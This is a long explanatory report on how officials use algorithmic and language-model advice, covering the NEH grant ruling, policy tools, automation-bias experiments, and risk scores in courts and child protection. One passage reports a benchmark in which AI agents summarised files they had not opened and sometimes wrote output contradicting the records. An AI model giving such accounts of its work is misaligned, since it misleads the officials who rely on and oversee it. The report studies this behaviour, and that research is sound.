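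McMahon ruled against the government on 7 May 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reports that she permanently blocked the cancellations. According to the law firm Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), she ordered the agency to reinstate the grants and barred the government from spending the money elsewhere.

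The case has since gone to the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* describes the question there as whether the cancellations violated the right to equal protection. McMahon had also ruled that DOGE had no legal authority over the grants. The appeals judges could uphold her decision on that ground alone, without deciding who is responsible for a model's classifications.

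### Instructions that leave the task open

Fox's prompt was crude, but it stated the task clearly. Officials can also give software an instruction so loose that the model has to work out what to do. Kozachek and Srivastava tested such instructions on ten language models, using four invented public services: a city's participatory budget, a hospital's staffing plan, a college's course catalogue and a river-monitoring programme. Each service had a folder of records, procedures and deadlines containing hidden problems that an attentive reader could find and correct, such as a gap in the data or a review awaiting a decision.

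With open-ended prompts such as "Do what you want", the models opened the records in 96.9 per cent of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7 per cent. When asked for a short summary of the files, they produced something in 86 per cent of runs but opened the records in only half. Leaving the records unopened may sometimes have been a fair reading of the request, because a model could describe the files from their names and the introductory note. But a manager who received the summary would probably assume that the model had read the files.

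The researchers also tried an instruction closer to what a busy manager might write, asking the model to look at the files and see what needed doing. Nine of the models mentioned at least one of the hidden problems in 59 per cent of runs but worked on one in only 3 per cent. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on a problem in 87 per cent of its runs, but in 35 per cent it wrote a file that contradicted the records. The models could not ask the user questions, which probably made them look more passive than they would be in an office. Most were small or old by late 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems.

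*Read and Ignore* measured what AI agents opened, what they wrote and whether their figures matched the records. Despite its title, it didn't test whether the agents followed the procedures in the folders. To find that out about its own rules, an office would have to add tasks in which following a rule leads to a visibly different result from ignoring it.

Small changes in wording had large effects. In the college example, one small model's output included a statement that it needed an instruction in 60 per cent of runs. When the researchers rephrased the prompt without changing its meaning, the figure fell to zero with one version and rose to 100 per cent with another. Each new version had only ten runs, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. A department that edits a prompt for readability should therefore retest it, as it would after changing a rule.

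Choosing between models also involved a value judgement. The researchers' own university used the test to pick an assistant for advising applicants. It counted files that contradicted the records as failures and treated generic text as a less serious problem, so it chose Mistral Small, which produced very little but never contradicted the records. A university that cared more about getting some useful work from the assistant might have reversed the ranking.

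### Evidence and challenge in policy advice

Critics of prompts and themes should compare them with how governments make policy without them. Laura Gilbert used to run the UK government's Incubator for AI, where Consult originated. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) recalls seeing four men from the same school produce a policy overnight in Downing Street, with pizza and beer, for announcement the next morning. In her experience, policies usually fail because nobody asked the questions that would have exposed their flaws, particularly questions for the people who have to deliver them.

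One of her examples is a 2014 reform of the probation service in England and Wales. Without a pilot, the Ministry of Justice handed lower-risk offenders to 21 private companies, which it would pay partly by results. Data on reoffending take two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute them to a particular company. The number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22 per cent, and ending the contracts early cost £467 million. Her other example is a 2022 instruction to prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents". Ministers had no evidence that the public minded the word, and apparently nobody had looked at 60 years of research on how labels affect offenders.

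A tool that finds and summarises research would have helped more with the second policy than with the first. It could have found the studies on labelling within minutes, along with Gilbert's own caveat that no clean study shows that the word "resident" reduces reoffending. But probation staff objected to the 2014 reform, and the ministry went ahead anyway. A department that overrules its own experts may disregard a well-referenced summary just as easily.

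The Institute for Government also sees benefits, because ministers who can ask a language model about an unfamiliar subject may challenge their officials better. But it worries that they may instead arrive with superficial talking points on any subject and become attached to them, which would make it harder for officials to give good advice. A minister's private office decides which papers deserve attention, and it loses some of that influence when the minister can ask a chatbot directly.

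That loss isn't always bad, since officials can use their control of the papers to keep unwelcome options from a minister. Much depends on the question the minister types. Asking for reasons to ban a word will produce them, whereas asking for the best evidence against the ban would have brought up the research that Gilbert thinks went unread. A minister can therefore use the same model to test a proposal or to get a more articulate case for it than the four men with the pizza offered.

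When a model writes the first draft of a briefing, it may put one political principle ahead of another without making the choice explicit. An adviser who doesn't notice may then recommend something that the minister's own values would rule out. The Institute for Government argues that advisers should check a draft for these trade-offs, much as they would check a colleague's. Models also tend to give standard answers. They have little information about which hospital targets staff have learned to game, for example, so the institute wants advisers to add knowledge that nobody has written down.

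The choice of documents matters as much as the prompt. The government demonstrated Redbox, a language-model tool for civil servants, by having it analyse a paper on problems with the electricity grid and summarise a regulator's ideas for solving them. A person had chosen both documents. If the best idea had been in a consumer group's report, the summary would have missed it however the prompt was worded.

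Scores for the strength of evidence can hide similar choices. *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool*, from Policy Atlas, reports that its developers first had a language model give each source a single rating. Users found the rating hard to interpret because they couldn't always see how the tool had reached it. A single number also had to cover documents with quite different strengths, so the developers separated the type of evidence from the score. An adviser who sees "small randomised trial" beside one source and "large survey without a comparison group" beside another can disagree with the tool about which deserves more weight, whereas two scores of seven out of ten wouldn't show the adviser that there was anything to disagree about.

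## Experiments on officials who receive algorithmic advice

An adviser who can see why a tool scored a source seven out of ten can disagree with the score, but may still go along with it. It is hard to tell from office records how often this happens. Officials accept most recommendations, but their own judgement and the tool's score may rest on the same facts, and high-scoring cases differ from low-scoring ones in many ways besides the score.

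In a vignette experiment, all participants read the same short, invented case, and researchers randomly vary one feature of the advice. For example, researchers might give 200 caseworkers an invented disability claim. They tell a random half that software put the claimant's chance of qualifying at 20 per cent, and the other half that an experienced colleague did. If 60 of the first hundred refuse the claim and 45 of the second hundred do, the source of the advice explains the 15-point gap, apart from chance, because the two groups were otherwise treated the same. Researchers could test the content of the advice in the same way by giving some caseworkers a score of 20 and others a score of 80.

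Researchers have used such experiments to look for automation bias and selective adherence. Automation bias means following a tool's advice even when other information indicates it is wrong, and psychologists have often found it among pilots and clinicians. Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or an existing belief. An official with automation bias would accept a low score for anybody, whereas one showing selective adherence would accept it for some people and question it for others.

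### Three Dutch experiments

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for both. Participants acted as board members of an invented Dutch secondary school that had hired three teachers on trial and could keep only two. Real school boards in the Netherlands include parents and other volunteers, so members of the public could plausibly face this choice. A table showed each teacher's score from 1 to 10 for future performance and a short written assessment by a personnel officer. Half the participants were told that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and half that consultants had. Both groups were told that the scores were 95 per cent accurate.

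The three scores were 4, 6 and 8, and the teacher who scored 4 never had the worst written assessment, so anyone who dismissed that teacher was following the score against the other evidence. If people defer to software in particular, more of them should dismiss that teacher when the score comes from the algorithm.

The second and third studies also varied the name of the teacher with the lowest score. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname and others saw El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. This comparison included only participants of Dutch descent (792 in study 2 and 1,203 in study 3).

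| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 605 citizens | 904 citizens | 1,345 civil servants |
| Date | February 2020 | March 2020 | February 2021 |
| Followed the low score from the algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Followed the low score from consultants | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Followed it for a teacher with a Dutch name | not tested | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Followed it for a teacher called El Amrani | not tested | 12.3% | 5.0% |

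Whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants made no clear difference to how often citizens followed it. In the first two studies combined, 11.1 per cent followed the algorithm and 10.5 per cent followed the consultants, an odds ratio of 1.07 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.77 to 1.48). If the rate for consultants is right, the true rate for the algorithm is probably between about 8 and 15 per cent, so a small bias remains possible. Civil servants were clearly less willing to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants, with an odds ratio of 0.54.

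Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no automation bias, in the sense that people did not defer to software more than to experts. About one citizen in ten still followed the algorithm against the written assessment, which was not obviously a mistake given the algorithm's claimed accuracy of 95 per cent.

The experiment also put the conflicting evidence next to the score, so it couldn't detect a failure to look for other information, which psychologists who study automation count as part of the same bias. In the disability claim, the conflicting evidence was on page 87, and people who give proper weight to such evidence when it is on the screen may never search the file for it.

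The evidence for selective adherence is weaker than the headline result suggests. In study 2, citizens followed the low score more often when the teacher was called El Amrani, with an odds ratio of 1.50. If names made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 8 per cent of the time. Because the researchers had predicted the direction, they could halve that figure and call the result significant.

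Most of the gap also came from people who had received human advice. When the scores came from consultants, the share who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher rose from 6.2 per cent for a Dutch name to 12.9 per cent for El Amrani. When they came from the algorithm, it rose only from 10.6 to 11.6 per cent. The difference between these increases could be due to chance, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat them as one effect that applies to both kinds of advice. That reading is defensible, but the experiment gives little direct evidence that citizens follow algorithms selectively.

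### Why the civil servants differed

The effect of the name reversed among civil servants. They were less likely to dismiss El Amrani than a teacher with a Dutch name and the same score (odds ratio 0.57, statistically significant).

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to the childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authorities had used a learning algorithm to select benefit applications for checks, and nationality was one of its criteria. Officials then wrongly accused families, many with dual nationality, of fraud, and some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned in mid-January 2021, and the survey went out on 2 February. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms.

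If the scandal made civil servants wary of algorithms, those who knew nothing of government algorithms should have been less wary. The researchers checked this with the 498 participants who said they were unfamiliar with such uses. In that group, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent followed the consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it, because only about 90 people in the whole study followed the low score from either source, and a subgroup of 498 is too small to distinguish no wariness from a moderate amount.

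That check also concerns the algorithm, not the teacher's name. El Amrani also did better when the scores came from consultants, with the dismissal rate falling from 10.7 to 7.1 per cent. A lesson about ethnic discrimination would explain this better than one about faulty software. A wish to look fair would also explain it, since a government-owned research programme ran the survey panel. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc acknowledge this possibility. They are more sceptical that professional training simply makes civil servants less prejudiced, because other studies have found discrimination by trained officials.

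The civil servants in study 3 were also about eight years older on average than the citizens in study 2, more of them were men, and more had higher education. In study 3 the teacher with the lowest score always had the best written assessment, but in study 2 that teacher sometimes had only a mixed one. The scandal is a plausible cause of the different results, but study 2 surveyed citizens before it and study 3 surveyed civil servants after it, so comparing them can't show whether the scandal or the change of participants was responsible. A survey of a new sample of citizens in February 2021 would have helped. If they had also favoured El Amrani, the scandal would be the more likely explanation, and if they hadn't, something about civil servants would be.

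### Police officers and advice that fits their judgement

Advice can also confirm an official's professional intuition. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing) and asked them to help seal off the area. Each scenario had a map showing two positions, and a mock AI system that predicted escape routes recommended one of them.

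The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which position they would normally prefer. Cash-machine robbers tend to escape by motorway in fast cars, for example, so the position near the motorway matched officers' judgement and the other contradicted it. The system recommended one of the two positions at random, sometimes with a short reason. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

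| Average trust | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice clashed with officers' judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice matched officers' judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted matching advice more, by about 0.4 points, and those who trusted the advice more were somewhat more likely to follow it. Explanations had no significant effect. Judging by the averages, they may have helped a little when the advice clashed, but the study was too small to settle the question. The margin of error ranges from a slight fall in trust to a rise of 0.4 points, as large as the effect of matching advice.

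The explanations were also weak. An officer who reads that robbers often flee by motorway learns nothing about how often the system is right. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested several forms of explanation for predicted crime hotspots on 180 lay people and just 12 police experts. None helped people to trust the system only when trust was warranted.

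Selten and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that officers only trust advice that agrees with them, because trust in conflicting advice was still above the midpoint of the scale. They interpret the result as confirmation bias, but preferring advice that matches one's own view can also be sound reasoning. Suppose an officer and the system each independently pick the right position 70 per cent of the time. When they agree, the chance that both are right is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84 per cent. When they disagree, the system has only an even chance of being right, so even an unbiased officer would trust it less.

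To find a bias, researchers would need scenarios with a known right answer, so they could check whether officers discount the system more than its record justifies. The published analysis also omits a group of officers who received no recommendation, so it doesn't show how much the advice changed officers' choices.

Police officers who trust their own judgement, whether out of bias or good sense, can catch faulty advice, but they are also likely to resist a fair system that contradicts their prejudices.

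### When a score changes how much risk matters

A risk score can influence people who believe they are deciding for themselves. It may change their estimate of the risk, which is its purpose, or it may change how much weight they give a given risk against other considerations. That weighting is a policy judgement, and agencies that buy risk scores generally assume that officials still make it themselves.

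Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested that assumption with 2,140 people in the United States. The participants weren't officials; the researchers recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. About half decided whether to release defendants before trial, weighing the risk of rearrest or a missed court date against the defendant's liberty. The rest decided whether to grant government loans for home improvements, weighing the risk of default against the aim of helping people on low incomes.

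To separate the two effects, the researchers needed to know both what people decided and how risky they thought each case was. Asking the same person for both would have drawn attention to risk even without a score, so a quarter of participants estimated risks and the rest made decisions. Half of each group saw the score. The researchers used the average estimate for each case as a stand-in for how risky the decision-makers thought it was.

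In the loan experiment, the score cut the average estimate of default risk from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent and made the estimates more accurate. In the researchers' simulations, this alone reduced rejections from 22.2 to 14.9 per cent. But people who saw the score were also more cautious at any given level of estimated risk. An applicant with an estimated risk of 30 per cent had an 8.7 per cent chance of rejection without the score and an 18.8 per cent chance with it. This added caution cancelled the whole reduction, leaving simulated rejections at 23.2 per cent.

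In the bail experiment, decisions became more sensitive to risk. If r is the estimated risk in tens of percentage points, the fitted log-odds of detention are

without the score: −2.74 + 0.60r

with the score: −3.88 + 0.87r

At a risk of 30 per cent, the chance of detention falls from about 28 to 22 per cent when people see the score. At a risk of 60 per cent, it rises from about 70 to 79 per cent. The change in weighting reduced detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and by 3.0 points for Black defendants, whose estimated risks were higher on average, so the gap between the two groups widened by 1.9 points.

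Participants didn't seem to notice any of this. Those who saw a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who didn't. The score altered the balance between harms without anyone choosing that change, whereas an office that sets a cut-off at least writes down a number that someone can challenge.

The design may exaggerate the effect. Only the people who estimated risks earned a bonus for accuracy, so those who made decisions had less reason to study the score. If they had ignored it, their rejections would have stayed the same while the other group's estimates fell, which would look like extra caution. Their decisions about individual applicants moved with the estimates, so they didn't ignore the score entirely, but inattention could account for some of the apparent caution.

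Green and Chen accept that lay people in an online task can't stand in for experts making real decisions. They point out that judges show many of the same biases, and cite an earlier experiment with 340 judges who passed simulated sentences. Seeing a risk assessment made those judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. That experiment didn't show whether the judges had changed their estimates or their priorities, so the test that distinguishes the two still needs repeating with officials.

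### Trials with language models

Language models give advice that is harder to isolate than a number. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department on a tool for unemployment claims. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator has to send them follow-up questions. The tool suggested topics and drafted questions on those the adjudicator picked. The adjudicator could edit or delete the drafts.

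In a randomised trial on real past claims, the department's quality reviewers assessed questions from the tool alone, from adjudicators using it and from adjudicators working unaided. Adjudicators rated the tool highly, and its questions were much better than those in the historical files. However, adjudicators who used it did not write better questions or work faster than those who worked unaided. The unaided adjudicators must therefore also have written better questions than those in the files, perhaps because they had more time than usual or knew that reviewers would mark their work. If a department had compared the tool only with its old files, it would have credited the tool with the whole improvement.

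The tool may also have reduced differences between adjudicators. That is good for claimants if their benefits depend less on which adjudicator handles their case, but if the model tends to miss a topic, all the adjudicators could fail to ask about it. The researchers used an open model that could run inside the department's own system to protect claimants' data, and a stronger model might do better.

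Accuracy matters more when the model answers questions than when it drafts them. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which accurate chatbot answers helped caseworkers with factual questions.

In a 2024 experiment by Fisher and colleagues, described in *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), people who interacted with a biased language model shifted their decisions about public spending towards its bias, whatever their own politics and largely without noticing. Selective adherence would have predicted a shift mainly among people who already leaned that way. The results may differ because a language model can give arguments for its advice, while the score in the teacher experiment came without arguments and appeared beside evidence against it. Officials who know a budget well might be harder to influence than these participants.

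### What invented cases leave out

The teachers in the experiment had no other decisions waiting. Aghion and Tirole's model implies that officials check less as caseloads grow, so experiments on unhurried participants probably understate how much busy officials rely on a tool. Field experiments avoid this problem but give less detail about individual decisions. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to different combinations of training and access to a legal assistant called JudgeGPT. They estimate a 6.3 per cent rise in resolved cases for a district with typical exposure to judges who had both the assistant and training tailored to it. Appeals fell slightly. But court records can't show whether a particular judgment would have gone the other way without the assistant, which a vignette experiment can estimate.

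Experiments with invented cases also present bad advice far too often. In the teacher experiment, the score contradicted the written assessment every time. An official who handles 20 cases a day with a tool that is 95 per cent accurate will see about one wrong recommendation a day, and may have stopped checking the files by the time it appears. An agency could test this by giving caseworkers a reliable tool for several weeks on closed cases, adding a few recommendations that the file contradicts, and logging which pages of each file they open.

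The experiments also leave out the threat of blame and the influence of colleagues. An official who overrides a high risk score and turns out to be wrong may have to explain why, while a colleague who followed the score can point to it. Blame can also discourage officials from following an algorithm. Dutch officials in early 2021, for example, would have found it hard to defend a decision by saying that an algorithm had suggested it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of real caseworker discussions and found that staff disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones. An experiment that shows one official one score would miss both the discussion and this difference in how staff treat scores.

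Finally, people learn from using a tool, and a single survey can't measure that. Both Dutch teams suspect that officials will defer more after long experience with reliable systems, as pilots and clinicians have done. In the first two teacher studies, only 21 per cent of the citizens who received algorithmic advice knew that public bodies used algorithms. Many officials now use AI at work, and what they learn from it depends on the feedback they get. A caseworker who seldom finds out whether a refusal was right may take the lack of feedback as a sign that the tool is reliable.

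## Risk scores in courts, child protection and employment services

Missing feedback also makes it hard for researchers to judge whether an official was right to override a risk score. If a judge jails a defendant whom the software recommended releasing, nobody finds out how that defendant would have behaved if released. Studies of working officials have dealt with this problem in different ways, and their results vary widely. They found that some judges would have done better to choose at random, while some social workers seem to have kept children out of hospital with the help of a score.

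### Bail judges and the outcomes nobody sees

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 of these decisions by 62 judges in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. Each judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also contained facts that the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address, the details of the charge and any warnings from a pretrial officer. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

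The judges overrode 18 per cent of all recommendations, including 12 per cent of those to release and 54 per cent of those to detain. Release rates still fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain, which shows that the advice influenced their decisions.

The law in this city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. A judge's overrides are therefore good if they reduce misconduct without jailing more people. Suppose a judge sees 120 defendants and releases 100, of whom 16 commit misconduct. The fair comparison is with an algorithm that releases the 100 defendants with the lowest risk scores. If the algorithm didn't release the same number, a judge would look more skilled just for being stricter.

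| Who would release them | Defendants | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Both the judge and the algorithm | 90 | 12 |
| Only the judge | 10 | 4 |
| Only the algorithm | 10 | Unknown, because the judge jailed them |
| Neither | 10 | Unknown, but not needed |

If one of the ten people in the third row would have committed misconduct, the algorithm's misconduct rate would be 13 per cent and the judge's overrides made things worse. If six would have, the algorithm's rate would be 18 per cent and the judge was right to worry about them. A researcher can't estimate the number by assuming that these ten resemble the released defendants with similar scores, because that assumes the judge had no good reason to jail them.

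Angelova and colleagues solved the problem by comparing judges. The court's rota assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the judges saw similar groups of defendants, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. Suppose that 12 per cent of the low-scoring defendants released commit misconduct when judges release 80 per cent of them, and 13 per cent do when judges release 90 per cent. Extending that trend suggests a rate of 14 per cent if a judge released them all. The algorithm's rate would then be 14 per cent, compared with the judge's 16, and about two of the ten people in the third row would have committed misconduct.

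In the real data, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and that 69 per cent did worse than if they had picked defendants at random. The 69 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 28 points. The 90 per cent figure is more certain. At least 87 per cent of the judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumptions most favourable to the judges about everyone else.

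The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 per cent if the judges had released everybody. Surprisingly, if both figures are right, only about 9 per cent of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct, making them safer than those the judges released. The 14.7 per cent estimate could be wrong by two points, and at the top of that range the jailed group would be somewhat riskier than the released one. Even then, the judges would have been only moderately good at distinguishing riskier defendants from safer ones.

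Judges might also have had other aims, such as preventing violence even if more defendants missed court dates. The researchers tested this by weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10 per cent, or about six judges, beat the algorithm. Better and worse judges overrode it about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar criminal records, so the judges who beat it did not do so by deferring to it. Years of experience and political party made no clear difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

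The two groups differed in how they used facts that the algorithm didn't have. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were also more likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or had a warning from a pretrial officer, both of which do predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and money. Better judges were more likely to release people on conditions such as drug treatment or supervision, while weaker judges relied more on cash bail.

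Weaker judges also overreacted to individual cases. After they saw a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, even though they had usually played no part in the earlier release. Better judges' release rates didn't change after such cases.

These comparisons are less certain than the overall result. Estimates for individual judges are noisy, and the researchers counted a judge as better than the algorithm if the probability of doing worse was below 90 per cent, so some of these judges may not outperform it. As a group, though, they had a misconduct rate 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's. They also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release between defendants equally likely to commit misconduct, so their lower misconduct rate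 did not come from treating defendants less fairly.

A court could respond to this result by restricting every judge's overrides, which would reduce misconduct on average but waste the skill of the best judges. It could instead restrict only the weaker judges, but it would first have to identify them, and even hundreds of cases per judge weren't enough to do that reliably.

### Sentencing in Virginia and bail in Kentucky

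Sentencing judges may lawfully consider more than risk, so it is harder to say which of their overrides are mistakes. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied judges in Virginia who received a score for a convicted person's risk of reoffending. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment, although the scores were explicitly supposed to reduce prison numbers (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote*, 2021, summarising a lecture by Stevenson).

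Judges' discretion explains part of this. They departed systematically from the recommendations, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that the judges had other objectives. Young defendants reoffend more, so youth raises their risk scores, but many judges think it makes a person less to blame. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judicial resistance to such scores, Virginia's young defendants would have received longer sentences if judges had followed the tool. A researcher who counted only reoffending would record the judges' leniency as an error, but it may have been a policy judgement about how much youth should matter. In an earlier version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges seemed to use the scores less over time, contrary to the expectation that officials come to rely on a tool as they get used to it.

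Overrides had a worse effect in Kentucky, where the state introduced a bail score to get more people released. *Ghosting the Machine* reports that judges ignored advice to be lenient more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Racial gaps in release widened, and total releases didn't rise. Summarising this research in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) explain that judges in whiter counties followed the tool's advice more often, so white defendants were more likely to benefit from it.

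Evidence from Kentucky also helps explain why judges follow advice. The economist Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that the recommendations changed decisions even though the risk predictions stayed the same, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendant. Albright suggests that the advice reduced judges' liability for mistakes.

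A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided some of the difficulties of these comparisons. A judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, another bail score, in randomly chosen cases. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, reports that the judge's decisions matched the recommendations 70 per cent of the time when the assessment was available. A judge would reach many of the same decisions without advice, so measuring the assessment's influence requires comparing this figure with the rate of agreement in cases where the judge didn't see it. A preliminary analysis in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) found that the recommendations may have been too severe unless a new crime is considered much worse than unnecessary detention. A judge could therefore accept the prediction but override the recommendation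 because they weighed those harms differently. The trial covered only one judge, and the bail study in the larger city suggests that another might have used the same advice differently.

### When the child-protection score was wrong

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk-scoring tool since August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A call worker takes the report, looks up the family's records, makes a recommendation and then runs the tool, which produces a score from 1 to 20. A supervisor makes the final decision. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that a child will be placed in foster care, it flags the case for investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it.

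For a time, a technical fault fed the tool some wrong information, mostly zeros where a family had a history, so call workers saw wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated what the scores should have been and could check whether staff followed the score they saw or the facts of the case, which could not ethically have been tested in an experiment.

Staff investigated 66 per cent of the cases that the tool flagged, overriding about a third of its flags even though each override needed approval. They investigated only 57 per cent of the cases it had flagged by mistake. They were also good at noticing scores that were too low. When the tool showed a middling score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of the families who should have scored higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. After the investigations, the agency offered services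 to more than half of the families who should have scored higher, but only 15 per cent of the others.

The workers may have reached a different view without realising that a score was wrong, because they had listened to the call and could open the correct records. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who start with the tool will be as good at reading the raw records. They also suspect that a screen listing the reasons for each score might have made the fault easier to spot, or might have led workers not to open the records.

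For the families at highest risk, the score on the screen made almost no difference to whether staff investigated, yet the share of these families investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent when the county introduced the tool. If the score had so little influence, something else must have changed. Perhaps running the tool led staff to pay more attention to family history in general. The before-and-after comparison can't test this explanation, but a later trial in Colorado offers some support.

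### Racial gaps with and without the workers

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examines what would have happened in Allegheny County if the tool had decided alone. The figures below come from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), which corrects the first paper using better data the county later sent.

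| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The workers' overrides removed more than half of the gap that the tool would have produced. In interviews, they said they weighed the whole situation and discounted records that seemed irrelevant. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a plain-language summary by the same team, gives the example of a worker who saw no connection between a prison term ten years earlier and the family's present circumstances. The tool counted criminal records even if they had no connection with the report.

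The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tool, however, because the simulation assumed that everyone with a score of 15 or more would be investigated. That meant far more families of both races than the workers investigated. A stricter cut-off would have led to fewer investigations and might have produced a smaller gap. But relying on the tool alone was also more unequal in relative terms, as it would have meant investigating Black children 1.36 times as often as white children, compared with 1.16 times for the workers.

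The correction also reversed a result about accuracy. In the original paper, the tool alone made correct predictions for 51.0 per cent of children and the workers for 46.5 per cent. With the new data, the workers were correct for 50.4 per cent and the tool for 48.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues now think that neither comparison can settle which is more accurate. The outcomes are selective here too, because the agency mostly learns whether a child needs foster care by investigating. Workers were also assessing whether the child was safe now, rather than trying to predict foster care.

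Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared the tool in use with what came before it. Between 2010 and the tool's introduction, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, mostly among the high-risk cases it flagged. It also reduced the gap in removals from home within three months by 1.7 points, or about half. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool, but their result is compatible with that of Cheng's team. In both analyses, workers treated Black and white families more equally with the tool than without it, although Stapleton and colleagues' corrected figures show only a tiny improvement. The simulated automatic rule was more unequal than workers' decisions with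 or without the tool.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

The strongest evidence that a score can improve decisions comes from a randomised trial reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). The trial covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. Families were randomly assigned to have their scores shown to the team or hidden, and a family that came up again stayed in the same group.

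The score ran from 1 to 20 and estimated the chance that the child would go into foster care within two years. It summarised the family's history with social services, which workers could already look up, and took no account of the new report. The team heard the report read aloud before anyone opened the score. The tool made no recommendation, so workers had nothing to override, and its use was optional. Workers recorded the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

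Grimon and Mills measured the results in hospital records, so they did not have to rely on the agency's own decisions to judge success. Children whose teams could see the score had 21 per cent fewer later hospital admissions for injuries. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7 per cent of the time. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just statistically significant. The researchers had specified the six measures in advance but not the method of combining them, although other methods gave similar results. By the standards of field trials, the evidence is good, but a second trial could easily find a smaller effect.

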